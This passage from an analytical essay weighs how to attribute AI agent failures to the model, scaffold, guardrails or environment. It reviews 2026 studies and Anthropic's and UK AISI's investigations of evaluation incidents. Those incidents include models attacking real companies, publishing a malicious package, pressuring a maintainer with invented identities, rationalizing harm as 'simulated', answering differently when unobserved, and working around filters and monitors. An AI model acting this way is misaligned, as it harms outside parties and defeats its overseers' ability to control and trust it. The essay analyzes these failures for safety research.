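A minimal sufficient set is the smallest group of messages whose repair removes the loss. The search tries single messages first and then larger groups, up to three, so it can handle overdetermined losses, which no single repair removes. No episode in a sample of 320 needed a group larger than two. When Sharma let faults occur at random instead of planting them, the effects of single repairs did not add up to the whole infrastructure effect in 27.8% of the episodes with an infrastructure loss. In 5.6%, repairing everything made a difference but no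 single repair did. These rates describe this simulator's faults, and the rates in real payment systems could be quite different.

### A settlement message that never arrived

In one episode, a customer pays for a $24.99 order, but the processor never receives the message that the payment has settled. The agent keeps checking the processor, sees no settlement, and passes the case to a person. The merchant ends up $28 behind the reference. When every message is repaired, the same agent solves the task exactly, so the three-way split assigns the full $28 to infrastructure.

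The episode has seven faults. The Shapley value assigns $14 to the missing settlement message, $14 to a reordering of messages at the bank feed, and nothing to the other five. Repairing either of the two would have prevented the loss, so both are but-for causes.

The missing message is an omission, but there is no dispute about whether it counts, because the simulator has a schedule of which messages should arrive. For a real payment, an investigator would need an equivalent norm, such as a contract in which the processor promises to confirm every settlement within an hour.

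An operator cannot tell from the equal split what to repair. The Shapley value would also have been $14 each if either fault had been enough by itself, but then the operator would have had to fix both. A minimal sufficient set distinguishes the two cases, but a search that stops at the first set that works would name only one of the two faults here. That is enough to prevent a repeat of this loss, but a processor and a bank dividing the bill would want the full list.

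The agent-only method attributes the $28 loss to the agent's decision not to ship the goods at the start. Shipping then would have avoided the loss, but as Sharma points out, the agent had no evidence yet that the money had arrived. Training the agent on this result would teach it to ship orders without evidence of payment.

Sharma's results are exact partly because the setting is simple. The experiments used no language model, so it is unclear how well the methods work when every replay involves chance. All the episodes come from one simulator, in which infrastructure can harm an agent only by hiding or distorting its observations, and cannot move money directly as a faulty bank transfer could. When the agent-only method substitutes an action, it chooses from only seven alternatives.

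### Faulty information and language models

Experiments with language models are messier, because the agent may recover from a fault or fail without one. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching documents several times. They took runs that had ended in a correct answer, corrupted the results of one search by making them empty, irrelevant, misleading or out of date, and let the agent continue. On questions that needed three searches, Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered correctly in 82% to 84% of runs, whichever search they corrupted. Even an obvious fault in the environment may therefore not have harmed the run.

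The agent failed in 100 of these runs. A language-model judge that read the transcripts named the corrupted search in 29 of them, and a method that repaired one search at a time named it in 41. Both had access to the correct answer. Pothuru and colleagues did not restart the runs without the corruption to see how often they failed anyway, so some of the failures may have been unrelated to it.

Another experiment changed a single fact in otherwise relevant documents. In one run, the second search should have led the agent to East Timor, but the altered text gave the name "Chris Harrison" instead, and the agent could not say who the country's president was. The judge identified the third search as the cause. One repair method, which kept all the other search results as recorded, correctly identified the second. Another, which let the agent continue freely after each repair, identified the first.

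Across 51 failures with an altered fact in the second search, the method that kept the other results fixed was right 59% of the time, the judge 49%, and the method that let the agent continue only 14%. The difference between 59% and 49% could easily be chance. The 14% is probably so low because, as with redrawing steps, restarting from the first search also repeats the second with clean documents, so the method blames the first. Keeping later results fixed has the opposite problem, since repairing an early search may do nothing if the later results still reflect the original error.

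Injecting faults into an agent's tools can show whether the scaffold should have handled them. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) record an agent's tool results, introduce one of 12 faults, and run the agent again with and without a fix in the scaffold. For the weakest of five agents, the success rate after timeouts was as low as 30% without retries and 100% when the scaffold retried failed calls. When a tool returned out-of-date data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever fix they used. So in most of the timeout failures, the missing retry was a but-for cause alongside the timeout. The failures with out-of-date data give no similar reason to blame the scaffold for lacking these fixes.

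A timeout produces an error message, but *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that a silent fault, such as a result cut short, gives the agent no error message to respond to. *SSCBench* (2026) observes that a later tool call can reveal the error in one run but not in another, even when both runs have the same fault and the same outcome. The fault may be a cause in both, but only the first agent had a reason to correct itself, and a score based on outcomes alone cannot distinguish the two runs.

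In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on one scaffold and changed one input at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the tool descriptions. They removed information, made it incorrect, or added irrelevant information. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on one set of tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on another. The drop varied greatly between models that did similarly well with unaltered inputs. On the first set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although Flash had started slightly ahead. Both the bad input and something about Flash itself therefore caused its extra failures.

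When Xu and colleagues removed information that the agent needed, they let it ask the user and counted the run as a success only if it did. If the agent failed because it didn't ask, either including the information or asking for it could have prevented the failure. Scoring this failure as a lack of robustness assumes that the agent was responsible for asking.

### Changing the model or the scaffold

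Other experiments run several models in several scaffolds to find out which matters more. What most of these papers count as the scaffold can include guardrails. The results differ enormously:

| Study | Design | Variation due to the model | Variation due to the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models in 3 scaffolds, coding | 3% | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 models in 5 scaffolds, medical tasks | 58% | 12% |
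| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Several models and scaffolds, coding | 2.7% | 0.3% |

The top row is calculated from the nine average scores in Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by at most 5. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran every combination three times on 107 tasks. Besides the figures in the table, 12% of the variation in their results came from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and 18% from differences between repeated runs. Both percentages for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) are small because it analyzes individual task results, and differences between tasks account for 32% of the variation.

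Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores on a public ranking, then built scaffolds ranging from a bare loop to one with retries, self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. The models were so similar that they were bound to look unimportant beside such different scaffolds. Wang and colleagues used models of different abilities and five existing products. None of these percentages measures how much models or scaffolds matter in general.

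A factor that explains little of the variation in results can still cause particular failures. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold accounted for only 0.3% of the variation, yet 13 runs failed because two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. The agent rebuilt a component with one version, and the grader crashed with the other.

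Changing one mechanism at a time gives more useful evidence than swapping whole products. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold whose functions they could switch off individually. One function summarizes old parts of the run when the model's input gets too long. Without it, the model Qwen3.6 reached its input limit in 67 of 72 browser episodes, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. Removing a tool for keeping a written plan made no clear difference to Qwen3.6 on the same tasks, but it reduced the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B from 18% to about zero.

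### When model and scaffold interact

The effect of the plan tool depends on the model. Such interactions between scaffold and model can make a scaffold look harmless on average. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 answers from six models and found that the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. But on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one scaffold, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

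The format of the tools can matter just as much. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote tool definitions in up to 32 ways without changing what the agent could do. Success on the same tasks ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the definitions. A version that worked as well as the original for one model could reduce another model's success to zero.

The browser tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiment show what this does to the question of fault. These are success rates for two models in three of the scaffolds:

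| | Codex | Claude Code | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 42% | 47% | 33% |

GPT-OSS-120B failed every task in Codex. Replacing the model with Qwen3.6 gained 42 points, replacing the scaffold with Claude Code gained 26, and replacing both gained 47. The separate gains add up to 68, more than the 47 gained by replacing both, so reporting them side by side would count part of the improvement twice. The Shapley value divides the 47 points into 31.5 for the model and 15.5 for the scaffold. But if the alternative scaffold is Hermes, the scaffold's share becomes −4.5, because Hermes does not help GPT-OSS-120B and makes Qwen3.6 worse. An investigator therefore has to say which scaffold the company should have used before assigning Codex a share of the fault.

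Sometimes neither the model nor the scaffold is defective by itself. In another test, Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function. The models found a tool and then called it by name, but the scaffold accepted only calls made through a special command. This happened to Qwen3.6 in 95 of 96 medical calculation episodes. Either a model that followed the scaffold's rules or a scaffold that accepted calls by name would have avoided the problem. To assign fault, an investigator would need to know who had agreed to make the two compatible. If the scaffold's maker had advertised support for that model, it would have a hard time blaming the model's developer.

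Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds, the smallest design that can reveal an interaction. It can also reveal failures that disappear only when both parts change, as with the broken monitor and blocker. Not every scaffold needs such a test. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components with a small model and found that adding up their separate effects predicted the results better than a formula that included interactions. That experiment does not show whether the same effects hold for another model.

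Repairs seem to interact more often. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompts, knowledge documents, reusable procedures and settings of a customer-service agent and ran it again. Replacing one item alone changed the outcome in 11.36% of cases, compared with 31.02% when other items had changed too. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the agent is a language model and its output can vary between runs. Still, testing one repair at a time could miss many items that matter, as it did with Sharma's overdetermined losses.

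Their system then learns to choose a repair from the transcript, without replaying the run, and the repairs it chose rescued 62.65% of 83 failed runs. However, it cannot replace the model. This creates the reverse of the agent-only problem, because a better prompt may compensate for a weak model, and the system would then attribute the failure to the prompt. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by alternating between repairing the scaffold and training the model, holding one fixed while they change the other. They accept a scaffold repair only if new runs improve without making other behavior worse. The order still affects attribution, because if either change would have fixed a failure, their method credits the one made first.

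### Switching guardrails on and off

*HarnessRisk* (2026) found that attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often in one scaffold as in another. Swapping the whole scaffold changes many things at once, so this comparison cannot show whether a missing guardrail caused the difference. Several other experiments vary guardrails separately.

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested their own company's product on four models, with 400 scenarios for each model and condition. These are the percentages of runs in which the agent carried out an unsafe tool call:

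| Guardrail | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Check the model's text | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Check the tool call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Check the call and revise the plan | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

Even the most effective version prevented only about a third of the unsafe calls, so an investigator couldn't assume that installing it would have stopped a particular one. The best guardrail also depends on the model. Checking the text worked best for Claude, apparently because Claude tended not to make a call after refusing in words, but it did little for Gemini. The lack of a text check is therefore a more plausible cause of an unsafe call by Claude than of one by Gemini.

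When guardrails overlap, it helps to test them both alone and together. *MAS-Guard* (2026) reports that attacks on groups of agents succeeded 27.1% of the time with no guardrails and 26.4% with only fixed rules about message routing, format and permitted abilities. Protections on each agent reduced the rate to 7.8%, and adding checks on message topics reduced it to 5.1%. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) includes faults that bypass a guardrail. It pairs each faulty run with a clean run on the same input, and treats the pairing as evidence that the failure came from the environment rather than a mistake by the model. However, a language model could succeed on a single clean run by luck.

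Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, came closest to testing all the parts together. They gave five models ordinary office and software tasks that always had a safe solution, and independently varied whether the task was urgent, whether the scaffold's summary of earlier steps left out the operator's prohibitions, and whether a prohibited action was technically possible. They did 1,200 runs across the eight resulting conditions. Agents almost never broke the rules unless the summary left out the prohibitions and the prohibited action was possible. When both were true, the violation rate reached 55%.

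A permission limit makes an action impossible, so the experiment in effect switches a guardrail on and off. No violations occurred when the action was unavailable. In a separate comparison across ten other kinds of task, restoring the prohibitions reduced the violation rate from 62% to zero, even though the agent could still take the action. For most violations, then, the incomplete summary and the missing permission limit were both but-for causes. The model's choice was also a cause, since many runs in the same conditions stayed within the rules.

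In four kinds of task, agents violated prohibitions in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when the summary kept them, so summarizing was not itself the problem. The 87% measures how often violations occur after a scaffold loses a rule, not how often real scaffolds lose one, because Ying and colleagues deliberately left the rules out of those summaries.

None of these experiments independently varies all four of the model, scaffold, guardrails and environment. Testing two versions of each would take 16 conditions, or 320 runs at 20 runs per condition, far fewer than Ying and colleagues carried out. They could do so many because every tool call went to a simulator. To run such an experiment on a real incident, an investigator would first need a copy of the systems the agent damaged.

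## Anthropic's evaluation incidents of 2026: an attribution that was revised

During security tests in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems. Anthropic had no copy of those systems, but it had the transcripts and the models, so it could restart the runs partway through with something changed. Within six weeks of its first report, the results had led it to revise its account of what caused the incidents.

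The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes how they went wrong. An outside partner, Irregular, built the exercises. In its prompt, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. They also ran without the classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

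Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found three cases among 141,006 runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer, it found a fourth that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, covers all four:

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
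|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared a name with a real company | Attacked the company and copied its users' data | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | A document named a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered one security firm's database | The session timed out |
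| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into a third party's machine and read personal information | The model used up its token budget |

### Two verdicts on the same runs

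In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as its makers intend. The prompt had said that the models had no internet access, and Anthropic argued that they therefore mistook the real systems they reached for part of the simulation. It also pointed out that its newest model had stopped when it realized the target was real.

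By August 31, Anthropic was describing both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, it called the alignment issues biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, where it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes that a sealed network would have prevented all the incidents. Both verdicts fit the equation for the deleted volume, with the open network in place of the broad credential. The open network, the model's attack and the missing guardrail are all but-for causes, so the equation gives no basis for placing the harm "closer to" any of them.

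According to the July account, the models attacked because the prompt had given them a false belief, so correcting that belief would have stopped the attack. But according to the September account, they would often have attacked even with better information.

The word "harness" also covered the work of two companies. Anthropic wrote the false statement in the prompt, while the open network was in Irregular's environment. In July, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. In August, it described a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment and denied that its own internal security had contributed. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the second makes it easier to forget that Anthropic wrote the prompt. Anthropic's July promise to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible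 doesn't settle who was responsible, because the promise is a rule for deciding what to repair.

Some press coverage kept the July explanation after Anthropic had revised it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* summed up the September findings with "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it," although Anthropic had reopened the question of whether the model believed it.

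### What the models said they believed

Anthropic based its July conclusion on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Some evidence against Anthropic's July account was already public. In July, Anthropic had quoted an early passage in which Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", before it convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The account also did not fit Opus 4.7, which recognized in all four runs that its target was real and attacked anyway.

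To test Mythos 5's stated belief, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

This gap is less informative than it looks, because the copies answered a direct question that the model in the run was free to ignore. The copies also had not read the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would interpret the same evidence differently, as the company had argued in July.

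Anthropic got better evidence by pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on publishing the package, around action 70, it said they might in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. The prompt alone cannot explain the fall, because its false statement was there throughout while the evidence of a real network kept growing.

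The scaffold may have played a part. Acknowledgments dropped to near zero after the scaffold condensed the earlier transcript into a summary, then rose to about 40% after a second summary. Anthropic notes these changes but reports no test of what the summaries left out. Ying and colleagues found that a summary's omissions could determine whether an agent broke a rule, so the test would be worth running.

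Mythos 5's answers also varied with their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers by default and 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not see. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it switched to claiming certainty that everything was simulated in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. These contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of a fixed belief. They may not be reports of one at all, since the model generates a new answer to each question.

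Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, the tool showed an internal signal that it was real. The tool can produce fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Even so, the company says that it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is odd after July. Written reasoning is a reasonable guide to what a model was trying to do at a given step, but it does not establish whether the reason the model gave affected what it did. Changing the evidence can help answer that question.

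### Changing what the models saw

Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from two early points, one of them just before the model committed to publishing the package. It edited a tool result to make the network look more clearly real or more clearly simulated. With signs of a real network added at the later point, the share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model's conduct did not clearly change. In one replay, the model wrote that this looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, and went ahead anyway.

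The model's behavior changed more when a line in the tool result stated outright that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

The other two models responded to different changes:

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Effect on conduct |
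|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added network details that looked real | No clear effect (about 45% of replays left the exercise either way) |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | None published the package by the original route |
| Research model | Made the real company look fictitious | Stopped in 0% of replays, down from 5.5% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | Stopped in 100% |
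| Opus 4.7 | Added a record of a business several years old | Acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner refusing access | Acted against the company in 23%, almost always just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Acted against the company in 0% |

So a false belief remains a but-for cause of the Mythos 5 incident. If the model had been told unambiguously that the internet was real, it probably would not have published the package, so the July verdict was right to that extent. But a model that stops only when it is certain will do harm whenever the evidence is strong but not conclusive, which is what Anthropic means by recklessness. Both verdicts concern this dependence on certainty, with the July verdict addressing why the model was unsure and the September verdict addressing why it went ahead anyway.

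The unambiguous line was also artificial evidence, because real network tools do not report that a host is not a replica. The model may have treated the line as a hint from the people running the test, in which case the line worked partly as an instruction.

The belief that mattered for Opus 4.7 was that it had permission. When asked, it said the company was real in 89% of answers and that it was authorized to access the system in 75%. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system. Unprompted, it raised questions of ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of replays. The false statement about internet access therefore explains little of this incident. The shared name and the model's failure to raise these questions explain more.

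The replays also changed the interpretation of the research model's decision to stop, which had counted in its favor in the July verdict. When Anthropic restarted the run from the point where the model recognized a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The evidence of a real company did contribute to the original decision, since replays with a fictitious company never stopped, but one good outcome is weak evidence of the model's general tendency. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

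This model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. When Anthropic gave it only unambiguous evidence that the network was real, it did not attack any real system, but it always looked for another target that might be simulated.

All these replays have limits. In replays that ran for several steps, another Claude model made up the tool results, and with them the company, the network and the package index. Language models also graded the outcomes, and Anthropic's researchers could not check every grade. They place more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. From the same point in the Mythos 5 run, the model left the exercise in about 45% of five-step replays and went ahead in about 77% of separate one-step replays. These absolute rates measure different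 things, so neither is the probability that Mythos 5 would have carried out its plan.

### Scope reminders and a way to stop

Nobody had told the models which systems they could attack. In July, Anthropic thought a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept them off the internet.

Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder, but stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its input. The rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns came after the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Anthropic attributes the decline to momentum, meaning that the model continues a course of action partly because it has already been following it. The company saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

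This is good evidence that a timely reminder would have interrupted the attack. It is weaker evidence that the missing scope statement caused the incident, because the run lasted nearly 1,900 actions and a statement at the start would have come long before the decision to publish. An instruction in the original prompt might influence the model more than a message inserted later, but a simulated version of the exercise suggests that it would not have been enough. The simulation stated a scope that contained no solution, and Mythos 5 still took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

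Anthropic does not report rerunning the original exercise from the beginning with a prompt that accurately describes internet access, which would be the most direct test of the July account. All the replays of the three main incidents started partway through, after the false statement could already have shaped the model's reasoning.

Anthropic has nevertheless changed its advice on prompts and now recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the network is open by mistake, the claim is false and misleads the model, but the instruction still applies.

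Giving the model a way to stop would probably have helped too. In other replays, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When the replay started later, after the model had debated whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time, so the option worked best before the model had started looking for alternatives.

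The early Opus 4.6 had such an exit command, but a fault in Anthropic's test code broke it. The model tried to give up when its target became unreachable, failed, and tried seven more times during the run. This is the clearest case of a scaffold fault among the four incidents, and a working command would very likely have prevented the harm. But the model itself had made the target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine. It also treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and never questioned whether it had permission. Anthropic has not replayed this run with a working command, and it investigated the incident less deeply than the others.

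### Which guardrails would have stopped the runs

Anthropic ran several existing checks over the transcripts of the three main incidents:

| Guardrail | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers from its products | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Action filter from its coding product | Would have denied 66% of actions | 7% | 55% |
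| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Would probably have missed it (flagged about 1% of actions) | Flagged it, but only because the model wrote that it had done harm | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

The result for the classifiers is true but not very informative. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens because the prompt described a hacking exercise, so switching them on would have prevented the harm by stopping the test. Even when Anthropic applied them only to the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each run, including many before the model reached the internet. Their absence is a but-for cause in the same way as the Queen's failure to water the flowers, since nobody was supposed to have them on during such a test. The tests lacked a check that allowed attacks on the exercise's targets and stopped attacks on anything else.

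Anthropic has since built live monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, and reports that they reliably catch these behaviors. This result would be more convincing if the monitors had been tested on incidents their designers had not already studied.

Counting denied actions also doesn't show what would have happened next, because a model can respond to a denial. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the action filter with similar actions, which the filter also denied. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a denial. The research model rarely tried again, but the filter denied so few of its actions that the attack might have continued anyway. Anthropic suggests that this run looked too much like an ordinary exercise for the filter to recognize the attack.

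The monitor's failure on Mythos 5 matters most for attribution. Its flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, leaving only the messages, tool calls and results. The claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well as the model. Guardrails that read a model's reasoning are therefore not independent of the model. Treating the model's bias and the monitor's miss as separate failures would count one cause twice, and correcting the bias might have fixed both. Since this monitor works after the fact, even a quick flag might have come too late for the first victim.

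### Putting other models in the same position

To see how much depended on the particular model, Anthropic had nine models choose the next action at the points where the original models had gone wrong. In replays from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held back every time. A different model would probably have held back at that point, which supports treating Mythos 5's tendencies as part of the cause.

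The result did not hold for every incident. In replays from the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbors, Opus 5 almost never refrained from attacking. A replay also makes a model continue from another model's decisions that it might never have made itself.

Anthropic therefore ran whole exercises in a simulated environment, with an automated tester that actively tried to provoke bad behavior. In the capture-the-flag version, the shares of runs with at least one severely harmful action were:

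| Model | Severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Anthropic's newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, improved on Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasizes. But several older models did better than both, including Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. The results suggest that Mythos 5 was an outlier more than they show steady progress. Another test measured how often models tried to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary coding work. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 70% and Mythos 5.1 in none, although Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try.

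Every model that did serious harm in the replication had said that the environment was at least partly fake, which was true. Repeating the replication would therefore not distinguish a model that behaves badly only in simulations, and recognizes them reliably, from one that mistakes the real world for a simulation. The original incidents show that Mythos 5 could make that mistake, but not how often the other models would.

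### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic then investigated why Mythos 5 reasoned this way but found no definitive root cause. Much of the model's training used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at practice tasks. In about 0.025% of practice episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. This happened mainly in flawed tasks where the intended solution was unavailable, and the model was again right about the simulation. The behavior became less common as training went on, which counts against the idea that training consistently rewarded it.

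Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without some early tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

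The supporting experiment started from a checkpoint midway through training. On a scale where 10 is the most biased reasoning, that checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and a version trained from the same checkpoint with more alignment tasks about 2.8. These scores are evidence about a general tendency. To connect the decision to the incident, Anthropic would have to put the rejected version in the situation Mythos 5 faced before publishing the package, and Anthropic reports no such replay.

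In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks with exploitable scoring. That version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did. Training on such tasks can therefore cause this kind of behavior, but the experiment does not establish that it did so in Mythos 5, and Anthropic says it does not regard cheating in training as the sole cause.

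### When the internet was open on purpose

One of the main explanations does not apply to an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a late-July hacking exercise for which AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

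The exercise ran 122 times across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. All seven models had internet access, so the difference suggests that the model contributed to these actions as well as the setup.

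However, the nine runs are not independent evidence. According to AISI, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Something similar may have happened with Opus 4.7. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left accounts with exercise-like names in the real company's system, and late in the run the model was searching for a user that the exercise's creator might have added. If an earlier run had left those accounts, one agent's attack became part of the environment that misled the next. Replaying each run separately would not reveal this.

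AISI lists several contributing factors: the agent's persistence, the difficulty of the task, open internet access, and the lack of both purpose-built monitoring and an instruction not to target outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But other agents acted the same way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt was not necessary for this kind of behavior.

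In October, AISI (2026) named alignment failures as a contributing cause, alongside weaknesses in its own security. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in models from other developers. This makes the July explanation harder to sustain, because the same reasoning about simulated targets appeared when nobody had left internet access open by mistake.

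They recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thought it was in a test. Whether models recognize a test also matters when comparing them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

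The two organizations agree on a norm for layered protection. Anthropic holds that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail, and AISI holds that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. In the dispute between the product maker and the customer, each side could choose a norm that made its own contribution seem ordinary. These two norms together rule that out, because an open network is a failure even if the model is expected to behave well, and an attack by the model is a failure even if the network should have prevented it.

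### The October report and METR's inquiry

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covers cases that Anthropic considers significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact.

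In the October cases involving restricted data and the web tool, the model worked around a restriction that was in place, so an investigator could not attribute the failure simply to a missing guardrail. Some of the October cases also came from internal use. In September, Anthropic had thought the severe behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. The October cases do not contradict that, but they show that the tendency to work around obstacles is not confined to hacking exercises.

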